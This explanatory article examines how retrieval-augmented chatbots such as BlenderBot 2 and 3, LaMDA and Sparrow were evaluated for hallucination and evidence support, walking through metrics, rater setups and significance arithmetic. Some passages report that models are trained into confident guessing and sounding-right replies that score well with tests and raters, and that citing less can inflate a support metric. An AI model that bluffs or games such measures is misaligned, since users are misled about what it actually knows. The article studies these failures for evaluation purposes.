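# Evaluating factual grounding and evidence support in retrieval-augmented chatbots

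## What do truth, support and citation mean for a chatbot's reply?

A retrieval-augmented chatbot searches the web or an encyclopedia before it answers. It adds the text it finds to the input of a language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and the model then writes the reply. Between 2021 and 2022, Meta (Facebook until October 2021), Google and DeepMind all built chatbots of this kind. Chatbots without search were known for making false statements in the same confident tone as true ones, and the companies wanted to fix this.

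To learn whether search helped, the companies had people judge the replies. Many of these raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Comparing the resulting percentages can be misleading because the raters did different tasks. Some looked for errors, some judged whether a good source for a statement existed anywhere, and others checked the reply against the excerpt on the screen. The denominators also differed, since one study counted all replies and another counted only the factual ones.

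### Where fluent falsehoods come from

Such a falsehood is usually called a hallucination. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), a study from Facebook's research lab, uses the word for statements that look plausible but are factually incorrect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it similarly, as a confident answer that isn't true. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's chatbot, uses the word more broadly when it describes models that hallucinate "unsourced statements". This broader use includes lucky guesses, which are true but have no source, while the other two definitions exclude them.

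Shuster and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. GPT-3 described him as a former Go champion at Google/DeepMind and listed conference posts and best-paper prizes, with the year of each. Cho marked the false parts of the text. Some of it is close to the truth, which is typical. Models often mix up facts about two similar people or things, and sometimes a single wrong word makes a sentence false.

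The fault arises because training rewards a model for predicting likely text, and a likely biography of a successful researcher includes prizes. Thoppilan and colleagues similarly note that a large model given the opening sentences of a news story will continue in a brisk newspaper style, with assertions unconnected to any reliable reference.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate at which calibrated models must hallucinate "arbitrary" facts, those whose truth nobody could work out from the training data, such as a private person's birthday. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur. The minimum applies however good the data and whatever the design of the network. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to go wrong on arithmetic, or on facts that tend to appear more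 than once in the training text, such as the titles of books and articles. Invented references are therefore not mathematically inevitable. Training after the first stage can also lower the hallucination rate, so finished products may fall below the minimum.

But that later training can encourage models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance. Developers tune models to do well on tests scored this way, so the models guess. Tuning a model to please human raters can also favor replies that merely sound right, according to work reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). OpenAI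 reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, but still called the problem stubbornly hard to solve fully.

A reply can also be wrong because it is out of date. A model's knowledge stops on the day its developers collected the training text, and making the model bigger doesn't change that. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) gives the example of GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot, which still placed the quarterback Tom Brady at the New England Patriots after he had won a Super Bowl with Tampa Bay.

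### How a chatbot looks things up

Retrieval augmentation means fetching text and feeding it to the model before it writes the final reply. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) describe a version they developed for Facebook. One model reads the conversation so far and writes a search query. A search engine takes the query and returns documents, five in most of the experiments. A second model then writes a reply from the documents and the conversation. Researchers say that the reply is "conditioned on" the documents, meaning that changing the documents changes the probabilities of the words in the reply.

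An older design searches without a written query. In the systems of Shuster and colleagues, one network turns the conversation into a list of numbers, and a paired network has already done the same for each passage in a stored copy of Wikipedia. The program fetches the passages whose numbers best match the conversation's. One variant predicts the next word separately from each fetched passage, then averages the probabilities, giving better matches more weight. If a passage with weight 0.8 makes "1977" 90% likely as the next word and another with weight 0.2 makes it 10% likely, the model gives "1977" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The remaining 0.26 goes to other words, including wrong years.

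None of these steps guarantees that a reply will agree with the text behind it. Komeili and colleagues published a handpicked set of bad failures, each with a different cause. In one, the model had suitable documents about the song "Bodak Yellow" but blended the evidence and credited Bruno Mars with working on it, because he had recorded other songs with Cardi B. In another, the search query left out the name of the venue the user was asking about. In a third, the model credited a research paper to the wrong authors, taking their names from a related paper. They also found that a model given the right facts may ignore them and write something bland.

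Models show a related weakness in tests of inference, where they must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that models can neglect the first sentence and go by whether the second was in their training data. The web page may also be wrong, a risk that Komeili and colleagues acknowledge and leave to separate work on fact-checking.

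### Four chatbots and what the user sees

Facebook AI Research released BlenderBot 2 on July 16, 2021. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* lists two sizes, with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The chatbot's replies read as ordinary conversation, but a developer can trace the search query and documents behind them.

The company, by then renamed Meta, released the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. Like its predecessor, it searches the internet and keeps a long-term memory. Meta put it on a public web page where it could learn from conversations with ordinary users.

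LaMDA, which Google described in 2022, can cite a source by putting its web address at the end of a reply or by linking particular words to it.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow shows the most of its source. Next to the reply, it displays the same web page fragment, up to 500 characters long, that the model received as input.

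### A true claim, a supported claim and a good citation

A claim is a statement about the world that somebody could check. One reply may hold several, and they needn't stand or fall together. When a football fan brought up Thierry Henry, one of the retrieval systems of Shuster and colleagues replied that Henry was the current manager of Monaco and gave his year of birth as 1977. The year is right. The job was right when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made up, and out of date when they checked the output. (The same underlying model without retrieval had him playing for England's youth teams, with a birth year of 1931.)

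A claim's truth depends on the world, but a text supports the claim if it gives sufficient grounds for it. The Monaco claim was false even though the stored Wikipedia text supported it.

A claim can also be true without any source to support it. If a village baker opened ten minutes late this morning and nobody wrote it down, the claim that she did is true but unsupported. In their working definition, Glaese and colleagues count a statement as correct only if common sense or evidence from a trustworthy source backs each factual claim. They acknowledge that this excludes some true statements, but they chose the definition because it is cautious and human raters can apply it.

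The third property is support from the source the chatbot displays. For example, a reply might date a bridge to 1911 and link to a tourist page that gives the same date, while the builders' records in the city archive give 1907. The displayed source supports the claim, but the claim is false and the archive contradicts it.

Strictly speaking, a page on the screen is itself a source, so any claim it supports has support somewhere. A claim can be supported by the displayed page and still lack support elsewhere only if the standard for a source is stricter. Google's definition of groundedness, for example, requires *authoritative* external sources, which would exclude the tourist page. DeepMind's raters judged whether the evidence shown to them was convincing, and Glaese and colleagues did not investigate whether the sources were trustworthy.

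A claim can be true and easy to source but still carry a citation that doesn't support it. Thoppilan and colleagues use "Rafael Nadal is the winner of Roland Garros 2020" as an example of a grounded reply. If a chatbot linked that claim to a page about racket strings, the claim would still be true and well supported elsewhere, but a reader who followed the link would find no evidence for it. Later audits checked individual citations for this fault.

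Users want truth, but evaluators measure support mostly because it is easier to judge. A rater can check support by comparing the reply with an excerpt on the screen, whereas establishing the truth takes research, and the rater may not know where to start. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding a reply in known sources does not guarantee its accuracy. Grounding does let users judge the reply by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it.

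A conversation with LaMDA shows how a chatbot can check whether a claim is supported instead of whether it is true. Asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply that named her among the artists who inspired Miró. That can hardly be right, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. Unlike BlenderBot 2, LaMDA drafts a reply before it searches. It ran the same search twice and got back text about Gascoigne that didn't mention an influence on Miró. It then replaced the claim with a sentence about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a museum's site. The final reply is better, but no step established that the original claim was false, and LaMDA could have dropped a true claim in the same way if the search results hadn't mentioned it.

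### One hundred replies, six percentages

An invented example shows how widely a single chatbot's scores can differ. Of 100 replies, 50 make one factual claim each, and the other 50 are small talk such as "That's a great idea." Of the 50 factual replies, 40 show a source. The source supports the claim in 30 of them. In the other 10 it doesn't, and we assume that no better source exists for those claims. The remaining 10 factual replies show no source, but a rater with a search engine could verify 8 of them. Someone reads all 100 replies and notices 5 false ones.

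That makes 38 replies that some good source can support, the 30 with a supporting source on display and the 8 without. The right-hand column of the table gives the same chatbot in a chattier mood, with half as many factual replies per hundred and the same quality in each. (Half a reply is an awkward thing to picture. It may help to think of 200 replies, of which the same 50 are factual.)

| Measure | What it is a share of | 50 factual replies in 100 | 25 factual replies in 100 |
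|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per reply | All replies | 5/100 = 5% | 2.5% |
| Groundedness | Factual replies | 38/50 = 76% | 76% |
| Informativeness | All replies | 38/100 = 38% | 19% |
| Share with a citation | Factual replies | 40/50 = 80% | 80% |
| Support given a source | Factual replies that show a source | 30/40 = 75% | 75% |
| Support over all factual replies | Factual replies | 30/50 = 60% | 60% |

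The error rate has halved because the chatbot says less that could be wrong, but it is no more reliable than it was. Groundedness stays at 76% because its denominator excludes small talk. Informativeness has the same numerator but is a share of all replies, so it shows the change by dropping by half.

Thoppilan and colleagues mention an extreme case, GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than for some large dialogue models. GenericBot would presumably make zero errors per reply, but its informativeness would also be zero. Its groundedness would be undefined, because there would be no factual replies to divide by.

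Real studies use all of these kinds of figure. Komeili and colleagues had crowdworkers mark factual errors turn by turn, which gives errors per reply. Groundedness and informativeness are Google's terms. Despite its name, Google's "citation accuracy" is close to the share with a citation, because it counts whether a web address is present. DeepMind's best-known number for Sparrow measures support given a source.

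A chatbot can raise that last kind of figure, support given a source, by citing less. Suppose the chatbot in the first column shows a source for only 20 of its factual replies, and the source fits in all 20. Support given a source rises from 75% to 100%. The wording of the replies hasn't changed, so groundedness is still 76%, but support over all factual replies falls from 60% to 40%. The 60% in the table is the product of two other entries, the 80% of factual replies with a citation and the 75% of those with a source that fits. Someone who knows only one of these two percentages knows rather little about what a user will see.

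Groundedness can mislead in a different way. The example assumed that no better source existed for the 10 replies with an unhelpful one. If good sources existed for all 10, groundedness would rise to 48 out of 50, or 96%, but the links on the screen would be no better.

None of the six percentages measures the share of claims that are true. Twelve factual replies have no good source behind them and the rater noticed five false ones, but those five may not all be among the twelve. Some could be like the Monaco claim, which has a respectable source that is out of date. Some of the twelve may be true but undocumented, or false in a way the rater didn't catch. If the rater missed as many false replies as he found, the real error rate in the first column is 10%. That is plausible because a chatbot's false replies can sound right, as the line about Miró does to anyone who doesn't know the dates.

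## Did retrieval reduce hallucination in the experiments behind BlenderBot 2?

Two 2021 experiments at Facebook's research lab led up to BlenderBot 2. Both compared the language model BART-Large (400 million parameters) with versions of it that could look things up, and in both, raters noticed fewer errors when the model had retrieval. Without retrieval, however, Shuster and colleagues' raters found something false in 68.2% of the model's replies, while Komeili and colleagues' raters did so in 7.1%. The teams had trained the model on different conversations, but the nearly tenfold gap probably has more to do with the raters and the information available to them.

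### Learning to talk like someone reading Wikipedia

Shuster and colleagues worked mainly with Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers on 1,365 topics, from e-books to toga parties. One person in each pair, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia during the chat, and the dataset includes the text the wizard relied on. The researchers trained their models to write the wizard's next reply. Part of the test data consists of 1,000 conversations on 58 "unseen" topics, meaning topics that never come up in training.

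The retrieval systems had to find useful text among 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Plain BART got only the conversation. It had been trained to imitate people who were reading an encyclopedia, so it learned to state facts without having a source to get them right. When a user asked which Elvis Presley song was its favorite, BART named "Love Me Do", a Beatles song from 1962, and said it came out in 1999. A system with retrieval chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956.

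The team also compared ways of combining the passages. RAG-Token is the design described earlier, which averages its predictions word by word. RAG-Sequence works out a whole reply from each passage, then weighs the results against each other. In Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), one part of the network reads each passage separately, and the part that writes the reply draws on all of them at once. Ordinary FiD doesn't train its retriever, so the team gave it one they had already tuned in a RAG system and called the combination FiD-RAG.

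### Knowledge F1, a score for borrowed words

People are slow and expensive raters, so Shuster and colleagues introduced an automatic score, Knowledge F1. It measures how many words a reply shares with the text that the human wizard used at the same point in the conversation. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in that text, and recall is the share of the text's words that occur in the reply. The score combines them:

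F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the wizard relied on the sentence "Bell patented his telephone in 1876" and a chatbot replies "He patented it in 1876." Three of the reply's five words are in the source, so precision is 0.6. They make up half of the source's six words, so recall is 0.5. The formula gives 0.55, or 55 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 100.

If the chatbot gets the year wrong and replies "Bell patented his telephone in 1867," five of the six words still match, and the reply scores 83. The reply "He came from Edinburgh" is true but scores zero. Knowledge F1 measures how closely a reply resembles what one person happened to read, so a wrong year lowers the score only slightly.

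Retrieval raised the score substantially. On topics seen in training, plain BART scored 17.4 and FiD-RAG scored 29.6, a gain of 70%. On unseen topics, they scored 15.0 and 27.8, a gain of 85%. These match the gains in "knowledgeability" reported in the paper's introduction. Plain BART's score also dropped more on unseen topics, by 14% compared with 8% for one of the RAG systems, as one would expect if retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned.

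A perfect score wouldn't be desirable. The human wizards' replies scored only 35.9 on one set of familiar topics, because people put things in their own words. When the researchers gave BART the text the wizard had used, it copied much more than the humans did and scored 61.2 on the same set.

Some changes that should have helped had little effect or lowered scores. On unseen topics, a neural retriever scored only slightly higher than an older word-matching method (22.7 against 21.6). With RAG-Token, a BlenderBot model of 3 billion parameters scored lower than one with 90 million (20.2 against 23.9), and the researchers suspect that the bigger model relied more on its own fluency and less on the passages. FiD-RAG's score fell from 27.7 with 5 passages to 15.9 with 100, which is lower than plain BART's score with none.

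### What the lab's own researchers found

For the human ratings, researchers from the lab judged 100 replies from each system, all on unseen topics. They saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the text it was based on, and whichever of the system's retrieved documents shared the most words with its reply. The questions included whether the reply contained some knowledgeable, correct information, and whether some of it was factually incorrect or "an admixture of ideas". Raters could also answer "unclear".

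| System | Passages read | Knowledgeable | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

(A figure like 68.2% can't come from exactly 100 replies. Presumably the "unclear" ones dropped out of the count.)

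The fall from 68.2% to 7.9% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Even the worst retrieval system hallucinated less than a third as often as plain BART. The paper reports that retrieval cut hallucinated replies by "over 60%". If that figure is a relative reduction, it understates the best system's result, which is 88%. It may instead refer to percentage points, since 68.2 minus 7.9 is 60.3.

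The differences among the retrieval systems are less certain. The gap between FiD-RAG's hallucination rate of 7.9% and RAG-Sequence's 9.6% doesn't support any conclusion. FiD-RAG's rise from 7.9% to 19.8% when it reads 25 passages is probably real, because it is about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). Knowledge F1 fell as well. Shuster and colleagues conclude that designs that fuse information from several documents hallucinate more easily, and that adding documents can do harm.

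A reply can count in both main columns, because it may contain both a correct fact and a false one. For one version of RAG-Token with a better ranking step, 97.7% of replies were knowledgeable and 20.9% contained hallucinations. If both percentages are out of the same set of replies, at least 18.6% of replies were knowledgeable but also contained hallucinations. A user who recognized the correct fact in such a reply might well trust the false one too.

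Across the nine systems that people rated, Knowledge F1 and the hallucination rate had a correlation of −0.95, close to the −1 of a perfect inverse relationship, which is partly why the researchers recommend the score. Much of that correlation comes from plain BART, which lies far from the other eight systems. Among those eight, which all use retrieval, the correlation is weaker but still respectable for a score that can't detect a wrong year. It is roughly −0.7, calculated from the paper's tables.

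This is the best evidence from the BlenderBot 2 work that retrieval reduces false statements, because the raters had good material to check replies against. But the raters belonged to the lab that built the systems, and they would have known that a system used retrieval when they saw a retrieved document beside its reply. Nobody rated replies on familiar topics, where plain BART would have been at less of a disadvantage. The baseline had also learned to state encyclopedia facts without access to an encyclopedia, so it had more chances to be wrong than an ordinary chatbot, which makes more small talk.

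### From Wikipedia to the open web

Komeili and colleagues replaced the stored encyclopedia with a search engine. To teach a model to use one, they collected Wizard of the Internet, a set of 9,633 conversations with 93,665 messages. One crowdworker, the "apprentice", played a character with a stated interest, such as a tennis lover whose favorite player is Rafael Nadal. The other, the "wizard", typed searches into a panel beside the chat, clicked on any sentences that looked useful, and wrote a reply. To encourage talk about current events, the software also ran every search with the word "news" added.

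The wizards searched on 84.8% of their turns. Wikipedia accounted for only 8.56% of the queries in the analyzed sample, so a chatbot limited to an encyclopedia would have lacked most of the pages people used.

The chatbot's two models, both versions of BART-Large, were trained on the wizards' queries and replies. The model that writes the reply used the FiD design. It received only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of its five web pages, so it could not use an answer that appeared further down.

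The query generator was only moderately successful. In about 25% of cases, its search returned at least one page the human wizard had chosen. The other searches may still have been useful, since the same fact usually appears on several web pages. But the model often had to write its reply from different material than the wizard had.

### Why Knowledge F1 barely moved

On the new test set, the model without search scored 6.8 on Knowledge F1 and the model with search scored 6.9. The search model scored 6.7 when it could also use a stored copy of Wikipedia. Compared with the large gains on Wizard of Wikipedia, these results look like a failure, which may be partly true.

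The score is part of the explanation, because it is based on the particular sentences the wizard clicked on particular pages. A chatbot that finds the same fact on another page gets little credit, and one that finds a different but equally relevant fact gets almost none. Both must happen very often on the open web.

But the score also stayed low when the model had the right pages. In a separate test on the validation data, Komeili and colleagues gave the search model the pages that the wizard had retrieved, and its score rose only from 6.9 to 7.5. A BART model that received just the sentences the wizard had clicked scored 23.1. So besides finding the right page, a model must pick out the relevant sentence and use it.

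Training probably made this harder. The search model learned from the results of generated queries, and if most of those pages lacked the fact in the wizard's reply, training would have done little to make the model rely on them. When the team trained it on the wizards' own search results instead, it scored 9.6 with the right pages. It scored 7.4 with pages from its own searches, and its replies resembled the human ones less.

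The team also trained the model to copy by adding a second task, reproducing the sentences that the wizard had selected. As they raised the share of this task from 0% to 95%, Knowledge F1 rose from 6.9 to 9.6, but overlap with the wizard's actual reply fell from 17.9 to 9.3. A chatbot that recites web pages gets a better knowledge score but is worse at conversation. The researchers didn't use this method in the model they gave to human raters.

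### Fifty-four errors against forty

For the human test, the chatbot searched the live web through Microsoft's Bing. In each conversation, a crowdworker played the apprentice and chatted with one of the two models, which sent eight messages. After each reply, the crowdworker ticked every label that applied, such as "knowledgeable" or "factually incorrect". Each model had nearly 100 conversations.

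| | Without search | With search | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated | 764 | 757 | |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% | 3.1 |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% | 4.1 |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% | 5.2 |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. It divides the gap between the two percentages by the gap's standard error.

About 54 of 764 replies (7.1%) contained factual errors without search, compared with about 40 of 757 (5.3%) with search. That difference of about 14 replies is a gap of 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so z is about 1.5. If search made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Komeili and colleagues call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.01, which requires a z of about 2.6. By this arithmetic, the reduction in errors falls well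 short of that threshold, while the gains in knowledge, consistency and engagement easily exceed it.

Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the replies as independent. Each conversation had one rater and usually one main topic, so a single strict rater, or a single topic the model handled badly, could account for several of the 54.

The model with search had fewer errors flagged even though it offered more information and so had more chances to be wrong. Raters called about 295 replies knowledgeable without search and about 352 with it. For every 100 knowledgeable replies, they flagged 18 errors without search and 11 with it. (These aren't quite error rates, since a reply flagged as false wasn't necessarily also rated knowledgeable.) Greater caution alone doesn't explain the drop in errors, because it would also have reduced the number of knowledgeable replies.

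As far as one can tell, raters had to spot false statements from memory while also playing a character, such as a tennis fan. This matters more than the arithmetic. The caption of the published screenshots describes a rating screen with instructions on the left and the conversation on the right. It mentions no panel for the retrieved pages, although the screen for collecting the training data did have a search panel. Komeili and colleagues also describe no step at which the raters looked claims up.

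That explains much of the tenfold gap between the experiments. Without retrieval, BART was knowledgeable in a similar share of replies in both, 34.1% in the first and 38.6% in the second, so only the error rates differ greatly. The researchers in the first experiment could see the wizard's source, and their question was broad enough to cover muddled ideas. The crowdworkers had no source and perhaps little interest in finding mistakes. The conversations may also have differed, so nobody can say how many errors the crowdworkers missed, but they could easily have missed more than they caught.

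If raters missed the same proportion of errors for both models, the comparison would still be fair, though noisy. But there is no particular reason to expect that. Search makes a chatbot more specific, and specific details are hard to check from memory. In one of the researchers' handpicked successes, the search model recommended a pizza place in Princeton and gave its correct address and phone number. If a digit had been wrong, few raters would have known. A vague answer from the other model, or one that put a well-known name in the wrong place, may be easier to judge.

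### The fall from 9.1% to 3.0%

The best-known figure for BlenderBot 2 comes from its launch announcement. Facebook AI Research wrote that the chatbot "reduces hallucinations from 9.1 percent to 3.0 percent" and was factually consistent 12 percent more often, and it credited the chatbot's ability to search the internet. The lab published the table behind the claim on ParlAI, its software platform for chatbot research. The table lists hallucinations as "factually incorrect", the same label that the crowdworkers ticked in the test comparing search with no search.

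| Chatbot and setting | Parameters | Factually incorrect | Factually consistent | Engagingness per chat (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2.7 billion | 9.1% | 75.5% | 4.08 |
| BlenderBot 2, search | 400 million | 5.8% | 74.2% | 3.89 |
| BlenderBot 2, choosing for itself | 2.7 billion | 6.0% | 79.1% | 3.88 |
| BlenderBot 2, search | 2.7 billion | 3.0% | 84.9% | 4.24 |

The 9.1% error rate is for the previous chatbot. BlenderBot 2 added search, but it was also trained on Wizard of the Internet and a second new dataset, of conversations that continue over several sessions. Any of these changes could have affected the error rate. The table has no ratings for BlenderBot 2 with search switched off, which would be needed to isolate the effect of search. The earlier comparison of BART with and without search is better designed because both models were trained on the same conversations.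 In that comparison, the error rate fell only from 7.1% to 5.3%.

The 3.0% is also the best of several results, and it comes from a setting in which the chatbot's job was to search the web. When the same model chose each time whether to search the web, consult its long-term memory or do neither, 6.0% of its replies were factually incorrect. This second setting is closer to the product in the announcement, which advertised memory and search together. In it, the error rate fell by a third instead of two thirds, and raters scored the conversations slightly lower overall than BlenderBot 1's.

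The gap between 3.0% and 6.0% is a hint that search helps, because the model was identical in both settings. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the second setting also brought in the memory. The table also doesn't give the number of replies behind each row. If there were about 750, as in the BART test, the fall from 9.1% to 3.0% would be far too large to be chance, and the fall from 9.1% to 6.0% would be less certain, with a z of about 2.3.

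The announcement admits that some hallucinations remain. But others have repeated both the number and the explanation for it. Even *There is no rose without a thorn* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2022), a critical analysis of the chatbot, repeats that the internet search module reduced hallucinated knowledge from 9.1% to 3.0%.

### Right pages, wrong replies

Komeili and colleagues published four kinds of failure, but only one, the incomplete search query, is a failure to search for the right thing. It involved a venue called Elsewhere, a name that is easy to mistake for an ordinary word.

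The Bruno Mars and "Bodak Yellow" error is probably the most troublesome for a rater, because the reply would sound right to anyone who half remembered his work with Cardi B. Filtering for reliable websites would not have prevented it. A system that reads several documents at once might be expected to make this kind of error, which fits the earlier finding that FiD-RAG hallucinated more when it had more to read. A model that ignores good evidence and writes something bland also wastes the search, but raters never mark its reply "factually incorrect", so it lowers the measured rate of hallucination.

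Lee and colleagues looked for weaknesses in BlenderBot 2 by talking to it. They report examples but no error rates, so their work can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. Several of their cases match the ones above. When asked for the real name of Faker, a professional video game player, the chatbot ran the sensible searches "Faker" and "Faker real name" and found a page with the answer, Lee Sang-hyeok, but didn't give that name in its reply.

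In other cases the chatbot never searched. When asked about the film *Doctor Strange*, it gave a wrong year, 2019, without running a search. Lee and colleagues noticed that it seldom searched on the first turn of a conversation, even for a plain factual question. They attribute this to the training conversations, which tend to open with small talk. A chatbot described as able to search may therefore still answer without searching, and the user of an ordinary chat window can't tell when this happens.

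The chatbot also had trouble with counting and with facts in tables, which are common on Wikipedia. In a conversation about Albert Einstein's children, it correctly said there were three but then mentioned two sons and two daughters, a contradiction a rater can spot without checking a source.

Lee and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the accuracy of the web pages in Wizard of the Internet, a problem that neither experiment measured. If a wizard clicked on a false sentence, a model that repeated it would earn a high Knowledge F1. They also found a few cases of the same problem in conversation. When a user asked about Lionel Messi's current club, the chatbot ran a suitable search but found an article that assumed he was moving to Inter Miami. He wasn't at the time, although he joined the club in 2023. A rater who only compared a reply with that article would have passed it, even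 though a rater who followed football would have marked it as false.

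## What did the ratings of BlenderBot 3 show?

BlenderBot 2 wrote its replies directly from several web pages at once and sometimes merged facts from different pages. Meta built BlenderBot 3 to copy out a relevant passage first and then write the reply. When crowdworkers chatted with its largest version, they marked 2.1% of the replies as factually incorrect, the lowest rate of any chatbot in the test. BlenderBot 2's rate was 3.1%, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it could also come from BlenderBot 3's model being about 60 times as large.

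### Copy a passage, then write the reply

The design comes from SeeKeR, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) describes how SeeKeR uses one language model for three steps. The model writes a search query, copies the most relevant part of the retrieved pages, and then writes a reply from that passage and the conversation.

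*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extended this chain. After each message from the user, the model first outputs "do search" or "do not search". If it searches, it writes a query based on the whole conversation, and a separate search engine returns documents. The model copies text from these documents, called a "knowledge response", and then writes the reply with that text added to its input. A code in the input sets which task the model performs. The model can also consult its stored notes about the user, such as "I have a black cat." If it uses neither search nor memory, it picks out something already mentioned in the conversation and bases the reply on it.

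The copying step is meant to keep the model from inventing facts, such as a date that isn't on any of the pages. In its training examples, the right output always appears word for word in a source document, so the model learns to select text instead of composing it. But it has only learned this from examples, and the published settings include no rule that blocks words from outside the documents. An exact copy can also be wrong. SeeKeR took the film director Wong Kar-wai's birth year from IMDb, which listed 1956, while Wikipedia listed 1958.

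The last step is less constrained. Its training examples are mostly replies by people, who put facts in their own words and add opinions and questions. To write like this, the model has to use words that aren't in the copied passage, and it can change or drop a fact when it does.

Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, measured how often the answer was lost at this step in the two-step system that SeeKeR builds on. A question-answering model found short answers to questions people had typed into Google, and a dialogue model turned each answer into a conversational reply. Only 76% of the replies contained the answer the dialogue model had received. This rose to 96.8% when the researchers had the dialogue model draft more candidates and chose one that contained the answer. The share of replies with the *correct* answer rose only from 39.0% to 46.3%, because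 the question-answering model was right just 46.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers inserted a made-up fact, that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic, and the reply repeated it.

Even so, the two-step design seems to help. Adolphs and colleagues had expert annotators rate replies at 100 points in the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The annotators found hallucinations in 7% of the two-step system's replies and 16% of those from a system that retrieved passages and replied in one step. With samples this small, the gap is about twice its standard error, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The annotators also rated fewer of the two-step replies as engaging, 53% compared with 66%.

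### Seventeen errors in eight hundred replies

The researchers tested BlenderBot 3 with the rating form from Komeili and colleagues' experiment, in which crowdworkers play a character and label each reply as they chat. They collected 100 conversations per chatbot, or about 800 rated replies.

| Chatbot | Factually incorrect | Knowledgeable | Errors per 100 knowledgeable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
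| BlenderBot 1 (no search) | 5.1% | 14.7% | 35 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 3.1% | 22.9% | 14 |
| SeeKeR | 3.8% | 41.0% | 9 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 3.3% | 46.3% | 7 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 2.1% | 46.4% | 5 |

(The last column is a calculation from the other two.)

Using the BlenderBot 3 report's threshold of p below 0.05, the largest model made significantly fewer errors than BlenderBot 1 and SeeKeR, but not significantly fewer than BlenderBot 2. The percentages correspond to about 17 errors for the largest BlenderBot 3 and 25 for BlenderBot 2, which gives a z of roughly 1.3. For the comparison with SeeKeR, z is about 2.0, so the difference is only just significant and would not be under the SeeKeR paper's threshold of 0.001. The evidence for gains in knowledge is stronger, since raters judged both sizes of BlenderBot 3 knowledgeable significantly more often than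 each of the three older chatbots.

We can learn little about retrieval from these results because four of the five chatbots can search the web. The exception, BlenderBot 1, also differs from the large BlenderBot 3 in size and in nearly everything about its training. BlenderBot 3 was trained on a much wider range of material, including question-answering collections and conversations in which people corrected a chatbot's searches. The researchers didn't rate BlenderBot 3 with search switched off.

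The smaller BlenderBot 3 helps a little here because it has the same chain of steps as the large one and was tuned on the same conversations. Its error rate, 3.3%, falls between those of BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which also search and have around 3 billion parameters, so there is no sign that the newer design reduced errors at that size. The rate fell to 2.1% only with the large model, which was also pre-trained on different text and chose words by a different method. Even that drop could be chance, with a z of about 1.5.

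An appendix to the SeeKeR paper reports a better test of search. Shuster and colleagues rebuilt BlenderBot 1 and BlenderBot 2 on the same pre-trained model, so that they differed only in their later training and in whether they could search. Crowdworkers marked 4.84% of replies as incorrect without search and 4.49% with it, or about 39 errors against 36, but the share of knowledgeable replies nearly doubled, from 36% to 68%. Changing the pre-trained model lowered the error rate more than search did. The error rate of BlenderBot 1, which cannot search, was 9.14% on its original model and 4.84% on the new one.

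With search, the rebuilt chatbot offered far more information without more errors that raters noticed. In the last column of the table, errors per 100 knowledgeable replies fell from 35 to 5. This doesn't establish a sevenfold gain in reliability because, as in the earlier test of BART with and without search, a reply marked incorrect wasn't necessarily marked knowledgeable too. Worse, a rater who believes a false claim may mark the reply "knowledgeable" and leave "factually incorrect" blank, which improves the ratio both by adding a knowledgeable reply and by leaving out an error.

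### The same chatbot, rated twice

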